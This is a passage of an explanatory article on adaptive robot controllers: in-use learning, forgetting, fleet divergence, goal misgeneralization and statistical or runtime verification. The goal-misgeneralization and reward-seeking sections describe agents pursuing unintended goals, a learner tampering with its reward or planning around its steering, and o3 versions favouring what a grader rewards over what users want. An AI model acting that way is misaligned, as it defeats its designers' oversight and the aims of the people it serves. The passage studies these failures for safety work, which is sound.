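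This flexibility reduces precision only slightly. On a fast figure-eight, a small Crazyflie drone had an error of 19 centimetres with RAPTOR and 17 with a policy trained specifically for that drone.

RAPTOR was less accurate outside its training range. For example, the unusually powerful simulated drone flew at the wrong height. A rule like Neural-Fly's could probably correct such a steady error in flight, because it would keep adjusting its estimate of the unexplained force until little of the error remained.

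### What an update needs and what it can damage

Updating the controller during use can therefore help in conditions absent from training, as the strong winds and the 10-volt test show. But each method needs a signal that shows whether the controller is improving. Minitaur's reward was its forward speed, measured by the laboratory's motion-capture cameras, minus the energy it used. Neural-Fly used similar cameras indoors. Outdoors, it relied on less precise satellite positioning, and its average error was 7.5 centimetres in winds of up to about 4.9 metres per second. That was roughly double its error in the wind tunnel at 4.2 metres per second, though the difference may be partly due to the less steady natural wind.

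Trying out changes can also damage the robot. A bad set of weights wasted a three-second walk on Minitaur, but it could break a large humanoid's leg. Starting cautiously can reduce this risk. The policy in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (Han and Feng, 2026) estimates which world it is in and takes fewer risks while that estimate is uncertain. In a simulated navigation task, its safety-violation score averaged 8.9, below the limit of 10, while ordinary domain randomization reached 35.9. It also earned much less reward, 50 compared with 83. The paper's safety proof assumes that the real world lies within the training distribution, so it doesn't cover unseen situations, although the policy also stayed within the limit in simulated tests outside that distribution.

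Forgetting is harder to notice, because the robot may keep improving at its current task while it loses other skills. In *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026), a policy for simulated robot arms succeeded at 93% of new tasks after training on them, but its success rate on earlier tasks fell from 90.8% to 16.6%, and it no longer succeeded at all on six of them. Training on the old tasks alongside the new ones, using demonstrations the policy itself had generated, reduced the forgetting.

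Only a little old data may be needed to limit forgetting. *Frozen in Time* (Mian, Cranmer and colleagues, 2026) studied a network that predicts fluid flow, not a controller. The network became less accurate on simulated flows after training on real experiments, but mixing in 1% simulated data restored most of the lost accuracy. The type of training may also matter. *RL's Razor* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts causes less forgetting than training on examples.

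A robot that walks on flat floors for a month gets no practice at recovering from a violent shove. If it keeps retraining on its recent experience, it can lose that skill, and people may not notice until someone bumps into the robot. The recipe that As and colleagues recommend does not solve this problem, because it phases out the older data as training continues. This gradual change steadies the first updates but leaves rare skills unprotected later. Neural-Fly avoids the problem because its network never changes.

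### Copies that drift apart

Robots that start with the same controller will end up with different ones if each updates its own. Pan and colleagues describe their policy as continuously "overfitting" to its current environment, so a drone in a windy harbour and one in a warehouse would soon have different weights. Even two identical Minitaurs on the same floor would diverge, because each would try different random changes. Random changes to about 130 weights are nearly perpendicular to one another, so if every round found an improvement, the distance between the two robots' weights after five rounds would be about three times the size of one round's change.

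Retraining during use makes a fleet much harder to test. A hundred robots that each retrain once a day would produce 36,500 different controllers a year, and a successful test of one would be only weak evidence about the rest. An update can also invalidate a safety proof, as the section on verification explains. If one robot starts to behave dangerously, engineers may not be able to reproduce the fault unless they saved the controller's exact weights.

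Smaller updates are easier to manage. Neural-Fly's coefficients differ between drones in different winds, but there are only twelve, so an engineer can record them all. The pull towards zero also gradually removes the effect of past conditions. Copies of RAPTOR differ only in their memory, which resets to the same starting values at every restart. In one demonstration, the team flew six different quadrotors at the same time with identical network weights.

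An operator who needs larger changes can collect data from the whole fleet, retrain one network on the ground and send it to every robot. This keeps the copies identical, but a robot with a sudden fault has to wait for the new network.

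## Whether the learner keeps the intended goal after transfer

A robot that retrains on recent experience can lose skills. It can also keep all its skills but use them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend, which researchers call goal misgeneralization.

Suppose engineers train a four-legged robot in simulation to walk to its charging dock, and every simulated dock has a blue lamp above it. They then copy the controller into a real robot in a warehouse, where a parked forklift also has a blue lamp. If the robot crosses a slippery floor, steps over a cable and stops in front of the forklift, it has kept its ability to walk but not the intended goal. This differs from slipping and being unable to get up, which is a failure of walking.

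Neither robot reaches the charger, so recording only the battery level doesn't distinguish the two problems. They need different remedies, because more practice on slippery floors would help the robot that fell but would only make the other robot reach the forklift sooner.

The word "goal" here describes the robot's behaviour. "Reach the blue lamp" is a good description of its goal if it predicts where the robot will go, even around new obstacles. The network doesn't need to contain a plan or a concept of a lamp.

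### How a wrong goal can survive training

Evan Hubinger and colleagues set out the standard argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). Their "base objective" is the measure used to score the network in training, which for a robot is the reward formula that engineers write. The trained network might itself search for the actions that best serve some goal, which is called its inner objective (the paper's term is "mesa-objective"). Nobody writes this inner objective. Training adjusts the weights according to how the robot behaves in the training worlds, so any inner objective that produces good behaviour there can survive.

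Let $J(\pi)$ be the average reward that a policy $\pi$ earns over the training distribution $p$. Let $\pi_R$ be a policy that heads for the dock and $\pi_G$ one that heads for the lamp. Then

$$\pi_R=\pi_G\ \text{ in every world with } p(\xi)>0\quad\Rightarrow\quad J(\pi_R)=J(\pi_G)$$

The reward does not favor the dock over the blue lamp, so which goal the agent learns depends on other things, such as which one the network can represent more easily. A blue lamp may be easier to pick out of a camera image than a dock, in which case the agent is more likely to learn to seek the lamp.

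Engineers can make heading for the dock earn more reward than heading for the lamp above it by hanging the lamp somewhere else in some of the training worlds. If they do this in one episode in a thousand, a robot that heads for the lamp still earns 99.9% of the available reward, and random differences between batches of episodes may hide the missing 0.1%. If they do it in one episode in ten, the robot loses a tenth of its reward, which gives a strong training signal against heading for the lamp. Varying the friction and the robot's mass would not help, because the lamp would still hang above the dock in every world.

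In the worked example, the learner had a wrong estimate of the slippery floor. But the robot at the forklift may have estimated everything correctly, including the floor, its own weight and the position of the lamp, so better inner learning would not change where it goes.

Hubinger and colleagues are concerned with networks that search for actions in pursuit of a goal, and nobody has shown that LocoFormer or RAPTOR does this. The adaptation of these two policies shows only that their actions depend on what happened earlier. An agent that doesn't know the payouts of two slot machines does best by trying both and then staying with the better one. It can learn to do this without containing a search procedure. But the equation above applies whether or not a policy searches, so the reward in training cannot separate two behaviours that differ only outside the training worlds.

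### A learner written by people and steered by rewards

*Mesa-Optimizers vs “Steered Optimizers”* (Byrnes, 2020) asks researchers to keep in mind a design in which people write the learner themselves, whereas Hubinger and colleagues imagine that training searches over algorithms and the learner is whatever the search finds. In Byrnes's design, the learner's code specifies how to build a model of the world from experience, make plans and act. The learner has one long run, during which nobody resets it or changes that code. A separate program watches the learner and sends it rewards. The learner works out what the rewarded situations have in common, adopts that as a goal and plans to achieve it.

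Byrnes doubts that designers can simply write the goal into the code of a learner that builds its picture of the world from scratch, because at the start the learner has no concept of a charging dock for the code to refer to. Designers therefore have to steer the learner while its concepts form. They could do this with rewards or by editing its goals with tools that read its internal state. The learner could also turn the concepts that a spoken command activates into goals.

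This design is modeled on the human brain, as Byrnes understands it. The neocortex learns and plans, and other parts of the brain send it steering signals. Someone who tries a new food and loves it acquires a new goal, and may later cross town to a different grocery store to buy it. Evolution, which is a search over algorithms, produced both parts, so the same system can fit both descriptions.

Byrnes gives several reasons to expect engineers to build steered learners. The most concrete is that outer learning can score a learner only after it has had time to learn. A walking robot needs a few seconds to identify its own body, but a learner that has to build a broad understanding of the world might need months or years. Evolution takes decades to test a set of genes, and Byrnes asks readers to imagine machine learning with one update per decade.

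OpenAI's robot hand trained on 13,000 years of simulated experience, enough for about 20 billion 20-second episodes but only 13,000 year-long ones. Byrnes presumes that a search over algorithms takes millions of episodes. A million year-long episodes would be about 77 times the hand's entire training. A steered learner would need one long run, or perhaps a few dozen while its programmers find the bugs.

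Byrnes considers this a drawback of search, but not proof that it cannot work. Simulators run many episodes at once, and outer learning can change the weights before an episode ends, but that helps less than it seems to because some lessons become useful only much later. If the agent learns something in January that it first needs in December, training has to connect the two across the whole year to give the lesson any credit.

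In 2021 Byrnes added that a search would have to solve the same problem twice. The hard part of designing a capable learner is getting it to keep improving its understanding of the world. The outer algorithm, which people wrote, has to build this understanding and store it in the weights. The learner it produces then has to build it again by some other method, which nobody designed, and store it in its memory. If the outer algorithm can already do this, it is hard to see why anyone would need the inner learner.

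A recurrent network could in principle imitate a program that searches a tree of possible moves, or one that stores and replays past experiences. Byrnes expects the imitation to run orders of magnitude slower than a program written for the purpose.

### Objections, and where existing robots fit

Several readers disagreed with the 2021 version. One argued that machine learning already relies on enormous automated searches, and that the resulting networks have improved massively while the algorithms people write have changed very little. If automated search produced the early successes, it might produce the later ones too.

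Others replied that search had already found a learner in GPT-3, a language model from 2020. It can use an article or a few worked examples that it has just read, although its weights stay the same and nobody programmed it to do so. Byrnes answered that such a model could not become generally intelligent without some way of updating its weights while it runs.

One reader suggested choosing a network whose basic operations run fast on the available hardware and letting training combine them. The reader expected the loss of efficiency to be far less than a factor of ten. Another thought it far-fetched that a learner found by search could never change its own weights, since training could also shape how it changes them. RoboTTT, the two-armed robot whose network changes a small part of its weights during use, is a modest step toward such a learner.

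This is partly a disagreement about words. Byrnes calls a learner human-designed if people understand its main mechanism, even if an automated search set hundreds of its details. Readers who count "learning from a book" as a learning algorithm will say that the search designed the important part of the same system.

LocoFormer settles one narrow point in favour of search, since outer learning found a way to adapt to new bodies that no engineer wrote. But LocoFormer doesn't test the argument about long episodes, because its memory reaches back at most 18 seconds. It also doesn't test the argument about solving the problem twice, because identifying a body is a small, closed task compared with understanding the world.

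Few of the robots described so far fit either design neatly.

| Controller | Where its learning during use comes from | What determines its goal during use |
|---|---|---|
| LocoFormer | Found by training | The weights, shaped by the reward in simulation, and the current speed command |
| Neural-Fly | A rule written by engineers | A target path set by engineers |
| *Simulation Distillation* | An algorithm written by engineers | Scores learned in simulation and then frozen |
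| The arm, Go1 and race car retrained by As and colleagues | An algorithm written by engineers | Reward measured on the robot |

The robots in the last row come closest to steering, but they began with skills from simulation and had people to reset them, whereas Byrnes's learner would start from scratch and run without interruption. The planner in *Simulation Distillation* combines a human-written method of adapting with a goal that no longer changes.

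### How each design can fail in the copied machine

If engineers freeze a network with the wrong goal and copy it into a hundred robots, all of them will have that goal. Nothing that happens afterwards will correct it, because the weights no longer change. Inner learning can even make matters worse by helping a damaged robot keep pursuing the wrong goal. If the robot that heads for blue lamps breaks a knee, and it controls its legs as well as LocoFormer does, it will learn to walk on the other three and still reach the forklift.

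A learner steered by reward can correct its goal after transfer to the robot, but only while it keeps receiving a correct reward. If a sensor used to compute the reward drifts, the reward will steer the learner the wrong way. If engineers don't transfer the reward program along with the learner, the steering stops, and the learner keeps whatever goals it had formed by then.

The learner can also infer the wrong goal from a correct reward. If the reward arrives when the robot reaches the dock, and the dock always has a lamp, the learner may form the goal of reaching the lamp. This is the same ambiguity as before, except that a later reward can resolve it. The first time the robot stops at a forklift with a lamp and receives no reward, the learner has evidence that reaching a lamp is not the goal. Copies that work in different buildings will receive different evidence, so their goals may diverge,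 as retrained weights do.

A more capable learner might avoid the reward signal altogether. Byrnes compares this to a person who refuses to try a drug for fear of becoming addicted. The person foresees that the drug would give them a new goal, judges that goal by their present ones, and stays away. Similarly, a delivery robot that values speed might predict that visiting the inspection bay would make it value speed less, and so avoid the bay. This requires a robot that can predict how its own goals will change, and no controller described so far comes close to that.

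Byrnes thinks that trying to prevent this by getting the learner to value the reward itself would be a bad starting point, because such a learner has a motive to tamper with the reward signal instead of doing the task. Byrnes would rather steer it towards something like "the intentions of the programmer". In the comments, Charlie Steiner objected that nobody has a coherent way to say what that means when the programmer is an ordinary, inconsistent human, and Byrnes admitted to struggling with the same problem.

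Another reader, Pongo, saw a possible advantage. A steered learner with bad goals has a reason to escape its steering as soon as possible, so it might make a clumsy attempt while people can still stop it. Byrnes replied that the learner may take a while to understand what the steering signals are, and by then it may be competent enough to plan around them. Both agreed that nobody should rely on the first attempt being clumsy.

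### The agent that followed a bad partner

In 2022, Shah, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind collected examples of goal misgeneralization in a paper of that name. In the two simulated experiments below, the reward formula was correct, but the agents learned a different goal from the intended one.

The first agent had a memory and moved through a three-dimensional world with hills, obstacles and several coloured spheres. It received a reward for visiting the spheres in the right order and a penalty for visiting them in the wrong order. The right order changed between episodes, so the agent could not store it in its weights. In training, it learned to follow a partner that knew the order.

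The researchers then replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed it just as skilfully and was penalised repeatedly, although it could have avoided the penalties by standing still. The agent also received information about its own reward, so it had evidence during the episode that something was wrong.

The Bayesian account from the worked example suggests why having a memory was not enough. If every partner in training is good, the prior probability of a bad partner is zero, and no number of penalties can raise it. A penalty in training probably meant that the agent had strayed from its partner's route, so the right response was to follow the partner more closely.

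Suppose instead that one training partner in a thousand was bad. Suppose also that the agent gets a penalty at 5% of the spheres when it follows a good partner and at 80% when it follows a bad one. Each penalty then makes a bad partner 16 times more likely relative to a good one. After three penalties in a row, the odds are

$$\frac{1}{999}\times16^3\approx4.1$$

to one in favour of a bad partner, a probability of about 80%. An exact Bayesian learner would stop following at that point. A trained network might not, because such episodes are so rare, but a larger share of bad partners would probably teach it to use the penalties.

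### The agent that cut down its forest

Shah and colleagues' second agent trained continually, so its weights kept changing as it acted. It operated in a small grid world and earned a reward for each tree it cut. The trees grew back faster when more were standing, so the best long-run policy was to cut slowly when trees were scarce.

At first the agent was clumsy and cut few trees, so the forest stayed full. In a full forest, there is no difference between "cut as fast as possible" and "cut as much as the forest can sustain". As the agent got better at cutting, its reward rose, and it eventually cut down every tree. It then earned almost no reward for a long period before further training produced an agent that left enough trees standing.

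The agent in this experiment stayed in one world, but its own improvement changed that world from one with plenty of trees to one with hardly any, a situation it had not experienced before. A robot that becomes faster or stronger through retraining could also create a situation it has not seen before.

A simple calculation shows how little warning the reward gives. Suppose a forest has room for 100 trees and regrows by

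$$0.1\,n\left(1-\frac{n}{100}\right)$$

trees a day when $n$ trees are standing. An agent that cuts two trees a day can continue forever, with about 72 trees left standing. If retraining doubles its speed to four a day, it exceeds the most that this forest can ever regrow, which is 2.5 trees a day. The last tree falls after about 37 days. Until then, the agent earns twice its old reward, and anyone who looks only at the reward will consider the update a success. A count of the standing trees would reveal the problem within days.

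Retraining on the measured reward can therefore correct a wrong goal only after the harm has reduced the reward, and only if good policies still earn noticeably more than bad ones. Once the trees are gone, almost every action earns nothing, so good and bad policies earn nearly the same reward. Shah and colleagues' forest could grow back, so their agent could learn from later rewards. The forest in the calculation can't regrow once it has no trees, so no later update would help. Similarly, a robot that wears out a gearbox by walking faster to earn more reward could learn to walk gently only after someone had replaced the gearbox.

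An agent may also strip its world because of a fault in the base objective, rather than because it learned the wrong goal. In the calculation, four trees a day for 37 days is worth more than two a day forever if the discount factor $\gamma$ is below about 0.981 per day. If engineers chose a lower value, their reward formula would favour clearing the forest, and more training would only make the agent better at clearing it.

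Updating during operation is more useful when mistakes are small, show up quickly in the reward and are easy to undo, as on Minitaur's three-second walks. When damage could be slower or permanent, engineers would need to monitor whatever they want to preserve as well as the reward, and keep the authority to stop the updates.

### Varied training and reward-seeking

Moving the lamp and including bad partners both make training more varied, which generally helps a controller transfer. Recent research on language models raises the possibility that variety is also risky, because it may encourage models to seek reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on 3 December 2026 by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for why some traits of a model become more common during reinforcement learning.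 It quantifies the training pressures behind these changes so that researchers can test arguments about them.

The hypothesis that variety favours reward-seeking comes from an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*. It defines a reward-seeker loosely as a model that habitually reasons about how to get reward and then acts on that reasoning. In environment $i$, the average reward is

$$J_i=p_i\,R_i+(1-p_i)\,L_i$$

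where $p_i$ is the probability that the model reasons about its reward. $R_i$ is what it earns on average when it does, and $L_i$ is what it earns when it uses skills specific to that environment. If $R_i$ is larger than $L_i$, training increases $p_i$. But the local skills improve with practice as well, and if they catch up early enough, reward-seeking stays rare.

Variety affects how much practice each strategy gets. Suppose a budget of $B$ episodes is split equally among $N$ environments, and an episode in one environment is worth a fraction $c$ of an episode in any other. Each strategy then gets the equivalent of

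$$\frac{B}{N}\big(1+(N-1)\,c\big)$$

episodes of practice per environment. Take a million episodes, a local skill that doesn't transfer at all ($c=0$) and a general strategy that transfers by half ($c=0.5$).

| Environments | Practice for the local skill | Practice for the general strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 550,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 | about 500,000 |

Added variety barely harms the general strategy, but it leaves the learner almost no practice at the local skill. This simplifies the toy model, which also includes how quickly each skill improves.

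In simulations of the toy model with up to 10,000 environments, reward-seeking took over once the number of environments passed a threshold, which was higher when reward-seeking was rarer at the start. This result requires that reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as the local skills. *Physics of RL* calls several of the model's assumptions unrealistic, including that practice at the task itself does not improve the reward-seeking approach.

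Readers also objected that if a model must master the task before reasoning about the reward is of any use, that reasoning takes extra effort and adds nothing. They added that being useful in many environments doesn't distinguish reward-seeking from harmless skills such as arithmetic.

Evidence from trained language models is mixed. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that their grader would reward one thing while their users or developers wanted another. The later versions more often did what the grader would reward. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports an attempt to replicate this with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in many ways besides the variety of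 their training, so neither result directly tests the hypothesis about variety.

The same table shows why variety helps walking robots. If the general strategy is "identify this body and adjust to it", training on 100,000 bodies favours an adaptive controller over a collection of separate gaits. The pressure towards general strategies produces this benefit, so engineers can't remove the pressure without losing the benefit, and can only influence which general strategies are worth learning.

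LocoFormer's training gave it little reason to become reward-seeking, because walking well earned reward on every simulated body and reasoning about the reward would give no advantage. There is also no sign that a network of this kind represents its reward at all. For controllers of this kind, the case for varied training is clearly stronger than the case against it, because the benefit is much better established. On the real robot hand, OpenAI's automatically randomized policy clearly beat the one trained with manually chosen randomization ranges.

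General-purpose robots could be more likely to learn to pursue a high score instead of the intended goal. Suppose a robot runs on a large language model and trains on thousands of household tasks, each with its own scoring program. Folding a shirt and loading a dishwasher have little in common except that a program scores the result. Reasoning about what the scoring program will accept might therefore transfer between tasks better than any single skill, especially where the programs contain errors.

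A reader of the toy model pointed out that a robot can also exploit its reward without reasoning about it. If an overhead camera overestimates a robot's speed whenever the robot shakes, the robot will at some point shake by accident and get slightly more reward, and training will then make it shake more. This could happen to any small network that engineers retrain on real hardware, however varied its earlier training was.

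### Evidence from physical robots

There appears to be no published case of a physical robot that trained in simulation, kept its skills after transfer and used them for a goal its designers did not intend. The evidence for goal misgeneralization comes from simulated agents, and that on reward-seeking from language models. The physical robots' failures in the earlier sections were failures of skill: dropping a cube, veering to one side and tripping over a branch.

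One likely reason is that walking controllers receive their goal as an input. The G1's commands kept changing in training, so a policy that always walked forwards, or always towards the brightest part of the room, would have scored badly. The risk of learning the wrong goal is greater when the goal never varies in training and the robot has to recognize it for itself, as in finding a dock or handing a tool to a person.

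The lack of cases may also reflect how engineers test. They usually count falls, drops and completed tasks, so a robot that walks steadily to the wrong place counts only as a failed trial. To detect a wrong goal, they would have to separate things that always occurred together in training, for instance by moving the lamp to the far side of the room, and record where the robot goes.

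## Verifying a controller before deployment and after each change

A robot that passes every test may still be unsafe in conditions nobody tested. To make a safety claim that goes beyond the test results, engineers have to specify the controller, the conditions and the model of the machine that the claim covers. The controller's operating region is the set of conditions for which they have checked its safety.

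A statistical guarantee puts these limits into one line. With confidence of at least $1-\delta$,

$$\Pr_{\xi\sim D}\big[\pi_\theta\ \text{breaks a safety rule within}\ H\ \text{steps}\big]\le\varepsilon$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with its exact weights, $\xi$ is one scenario (a starting state and a series of disturbances), $D$ is the distribution of scenarios, and $H$ is the length of a run. The tolerated failure rate is $\varepsilon$, and $\delta$ is the risk that a controller with a higher failure rate passes by chance. The runs take place in a simulator, so the claim also depends on the simulator's physics.

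The guarantee applies only to the controller parameters $\theta$, the set of conditions $D$ and the time horizon $H$ used in verification, and only while the robot matches the simulator. Retraining changes $\theta$, a gale may lie outside $D$, a day's work lasts longer than $H$, and a robot with a worn gearbox no longer matches the simulator. The controller may still cope in these cases, but without a guarantee.

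Domain randomization alone doesn't provide an operating region, because somebody still has to check how often the finished policy fails, and where.

### Enlarging an operating region

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, combine training and checking in one loop. They tested the method on a cart that balances a pole and on a quadrotor that flies to a point and hovers. The safety rules limit the machine's state. For example, the cart must stay within 35 centimetres of the centre of its rail and keep the pole within about 46 degrees of upright.

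The operating region is an ellipsoid of starting states:

$$\Omega=\{s : s^{\top}Ps\le 1\}$$

The state $s$ has four numbers for the cart (its position and speed, and the pole's angle and rate of rotation) and twelve for the quadrotor. The matrix $P$ sets the ellipsoid's size and shape. To find a first region, the team uses a simplified linear model of the machine and a simple linear controller. They choose $P$ so that $s^{\top}Ps$ shrinks at every step, which proves that the simplified machine never leaves the region once it starts inside. A neural network then takes over, and the program enlarges the region as follows:

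1. It samples starting states from the region, picks a representative set, and pairs each state with a random series of disturbances.
2. It makes many copies of the network with small random changes to the weights, simulates them on the scenarios that currently go worst, and moves the weights towards the changes that scored well. It repeats this until the network obeys every limit in the whole set.
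3. It tests the network on fresh scenarios. If the network breaks a limit or scores too low, the program adds the failed scenarios to the training set and goes back to step 2.
4. If the fresh scenarios produce no failure, the program stretches the region along one axis and starts again. When it cannot find a network that passes for the larger region, it returns to the last one that did and stops stretching that axis.

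The final networks passed with $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 1%. The volume of the region was 6.14 times that proved for the linear controller for the cart, and 224 times for the quadrotor. The quadrotor's figure is much larger because volume grows quickly with the number of dimensions. In both cases, the region became about 1.57 times wider in each direction on average.

The team ran the same check on four kinds of policy trained by reinforcement learning with domain randomization. In the enlarged regions, these policies broke a limit in 7 to 20% of cart scenarios and 15 to 54% of quadrotor scenarios. Their training rewards had levelled off at similar values, so the learning curves did not reveal these failures.

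The comparison shows that a policy can appear fully trained and still fail often. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning could never pass, because the quadrotor network trained for over 14 hours on 1,000 processor cores, whereas each of the other policies trained for about 10 hours on one core.

### How many runs a claim needs

If a controller fails in more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of scenarios, the chance that it survives $n$ independent runs is less than $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ at 1%, 459 runs without a failure are enough. Estimating an unknown failure rate takes many more. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any failure rate, gives the number of runs needed to estimate it within $t$ with an error probability of $\alpha$:

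$$n\ge\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2t^2}$$

| Claim | Confidence | Independent runs |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate known to within 0.01 | 95% | 18,445 |
| Failure rate known to within 0.001 | 95% | about 1.8 million |
| Failure rate at most 1%, after no failures | 99% | 459 |
| Failure rate at most 1 in 10,000, after no failures | 99% | 46,050 |
| Failure rate at most 1 in a million, after no failures | 99% | about 4.6 million |

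The number of test runs needed doesn't depend on the size of the network, which makes sampling attractive for large controllers. A simulator can supply millions of runs, far more than a real robot can. To show with 95% confidence that a dangerous event happens less than once per 1,000 hours, a team would need about 3,000 hours of operation without one, or 125 days around the clock. A hundred robots could collect those hours in about 30 hours, but they would miss any fault that takes weeks to develop.

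The result also holds only for the distribution that the engineers sampled. Suppose a quadrotor always crashes when it starts in one corner that makes up 0.1% of the region. A check with 459 runs would miss that corner 63% of the time, and the guarantee would still be correct, because 0.1% is below 1%. But if the owner's way of launching the quadrotor puts it in that corner on every second flight, half the flights will crash.

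Repeated checking makes it more likely that an unsafe network will pass by luck. Each unsafe network has up to a 1% chance of passing, so if the loop tries 50 of them, the chance that at least one passes can approach 40%. Testing the final network once more on fresh scenarios brings that risk back to at most 1%.

### The verified networks on real machines

Curcio and colleagues tested two verified networks on a real cart and a real quadrotor, alongside the linear controller. One network had trained with random noise in its sensor readings and commands, and the other without it. Some tests used a powerful fan to disturb the machine.

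On the cart, the network trained with noise settled in 1.2 to 1.7 seconds in all six test conditions, while the network trained without noise took 14 to 20 seconds. Both had passed their safety checks with no failures, so the checks had not revealed this difference. With the fan on and the cart starting 28 centimetres from the centre, the linear controller settled in 2.4 seconds, while the network trained without noise needed the full 20 seconds of the test.

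On the quadrotor, the linear controller failed when the fan was on, while both networks completed the course. The network trained with noise followed the course most accurately. The scenarios in the check did not include a fan, so the guarantee did not cover flights with the fan on. The paper doesn't report how many real runs the team made, so readers can't calculate a failure rate.

The team also tested networks from the first stage of training, which had passed the check for the smaller region. On the cart, the network trained without noise could not steady the pole. Both first-stage quadrotor networks failed in a second, more detailed simulator, so passing in one simulator was not enough, although the test course may also have taken the quadrotor outside the smaller region.

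Curcio and colleagues conclude that a large verified region is "essential" for transfer to the real machine. But the networks with larger regions had also trained for longer, so the extra training may explain part of the improvement.

### A small verified module with the last word

The models that interpret camera images and written instructions are far too large for existing programs that verify neural networks. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) therefore splits the controller in two. A large model reads the image and the instruction and outputs a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1. A small network with two layers of 32 units receives this list and the readings of a few safety sensors, and it alone chooses the action.

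For indoor navigation, the safety sensor is a LiDAR, which measures distances with a laser. The small network receives 11 distances, spread over the half-circle in front of the robot, and chooses between turning left, turning right and driving forward. It has to obey five rules. For example, when the rays pointing ahead read 20 centimetres or less, it must not choose to drive forward. In general form, a rule requires

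$$\pi_S(s,z)\notin\text{Unsafe}(R)\quad\text{for every } s\in R \text{ and every } z\in[-1,1]^{d}$$

where $\pi_S$ is the small network, $s$ the sensor readings, $R$ a range of readings, and $z$ the list of $d$ numbers from the large model. Because the rule has to hold for every possible $z$, a mistake by the large model cannot make the small network break it.

Before deployment, a verification program divides the small network's possible inputs into boxes and uses sampled points to find boxes where the network obeys all the rules. These boxes form the certified region. During operation, if the input is in the certified region, the network's action is used unchanged. Otherwise, a runtime monitor checks the action and overrides it if it breaks a rule.

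| Simulated task | Inputs certified | Steps overridden | Success rate, without and with override | Violation rate, without and with override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional test world | 99.4% | 0.09% | 100% and 100% | 0% and 0% |
| Indoor, custom model | 78.9% | 0.12% | 73.1% and 71.3% | 1.3% and 0% |
| Indoor, off-the-shelf model | 91.2% | 1.13% | 80.1% and 68.2% | 2.7% and 0% |
| Outdoor | 82.7% | 0.74% | 89.6% and 87.2% | 1.6% and 0% |

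The override eliminated violations in all of these tests. Corsi and colleagues describe the loss of performance as small, but with the off-the-shelf model the success rate fell by 12 percentage points. The override can therefore disrupt the robot's task even when the certified region is large.

The team then moved a version of the indoor controller to a Stretch 2, a wheeled robot with an arm, without retraining it. The verification program had certified 77.1% of the small network's input domain. In 18 episodes with the override on, the robot reached its goal 61.1% of the time and never collided, and the override acted in 7.8% of steps. With the override off, the robot reached its goal equally often but collided in 5 of 18 episodes (27.8%). Chance alone would produce such a gap only about one time in twenty, but 18 episodes without a collision are still compatible with a true collision rate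 of up to 19%.

The 7.8% is a share of the steps the robot took, while the 77.1% is a share of all possible inputs, whether or not the robot ever receives them. A robot in a cluttered room could therefore spend most of its time in the uncertified 22.9%.

The certificate is also statistical. For the real robot, the program aimed for at most 0.5% of the certified region to be wrongly certified, with 97.6% confidence. Corsi and colleagues prove that the rate of violations is then at most

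$$\rho\,\bar d\,\mu$$

where $\rho$ is the wrongly certified share, $\mu$ is the size of the certified region, and $\bar d$ measures how strongly the robot's actual inputs concentrate in one part of the domain. If the robot received all inputs equally often, $\bar d$ would be 1 and the bound about 0.4% of steps. If $\bar d$ were 50, the bound would be 19%.

With three actions and five simple rules, the monitor could check every step, and safety would no longer depend on the certificate. Corsi and colleagues skip the check in the certified region partly because finding a safe action can be slow when a robot has a continuous range of actions and many rules.

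If obstacles are close on both the left and the right, the rules together forbid both turns and driving forward, and the robot has no command for standing still. The paper doesn't explain what the override does in that case.

### Why the guarantee depends on the sensors

The rules refer to LiDAR readings, not to the obstacles. If the LiDAR reads 10 centimetres too far, an obstacle 15 centimetres away appears to be at 25, and no rule applies. The robot can then hit the obstacle even though the verified network and the monitor are both working correctly. Corsi and colleagues therefore limit their claim to properly calibrated safety sensors.

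Laser readings can also go missing, for example when a shiny surface reflects the beam away from the sensor. The program averages neighbouring beams and recent scans, but if it still has no valid reading for a ray, it enters the maximum range of 3 metres. A glass door could therefore look like open space. Entering zero instead would be safer near glass, but it would stop the robot whenever a reading was missing.

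The 11 rays are also 18 degrees apart. One metre away, the gap between two neighbouring rays is about 31 centimetres, wide enough for a chair leg to fit. At a distance of 20 centimetres, the gap is still about 6 centimetres.

Using a separate sensor for safety helped when another sensor failed. In one trial, the device tracking the robot's position gave a wrong location, and the robot lost its way but kept avoiding obstacles. InnoCube's Safety Cage did not use a separate sensor.

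### What an update does to an earlier check

When the controller's weights change, the guarantee for the old controller no longer applies. Even a small change in the weights can change the robot's action. Suppose the small network gives driving forward a score of 0.49 and turning left a score of 0.51, and the robot takes the action with the higher score. If retraining raises the first score and lowers the second by slightly more than 0.01 each, the robot drives forward instead of turning left.

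In the divided controller, engineers can retrain the large model without voiding the certificate, because it already covers every list of numbers the model could send. If they retrain the small network, the certificate is void, and keeping it would be dangerous because the monitor would skip its check in regions where the new network may break the rules. A monitor that checks every step avoids this problem.

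Adaptation through memory leaves the weights alone, but it makes the whole history since the last reset an input:

$$a_t=\pi_\theta(o_1,a_1,o_2,a_2,\dots,o_t)$$

This makes an exhaustive check much harder. If each of the 11 LiDAR distances could take only ten values, there would be $10^{11}$ possible scans and $10^{110}$ possible sequences of ten scans.

Engineers could instead treat the memory as extra inputs, as Corsi and colleagues treat the numbers from the large model, and require the rules to hold for every possible state of the memory. For RAPTOR, that would add 16 inputs. This check would be very strict, because it would cover many memory states that never occur in flight. Corsi and colleagues did not try it on a network with memory.

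A statistical check can include the controller's memory without more runs, because each run simulates the whole sequence from the reset onwards. The guarantee covers only the histories that arise in runs of that length, so a check with 20-second runs doesn't cover what the memory contains after three hours.

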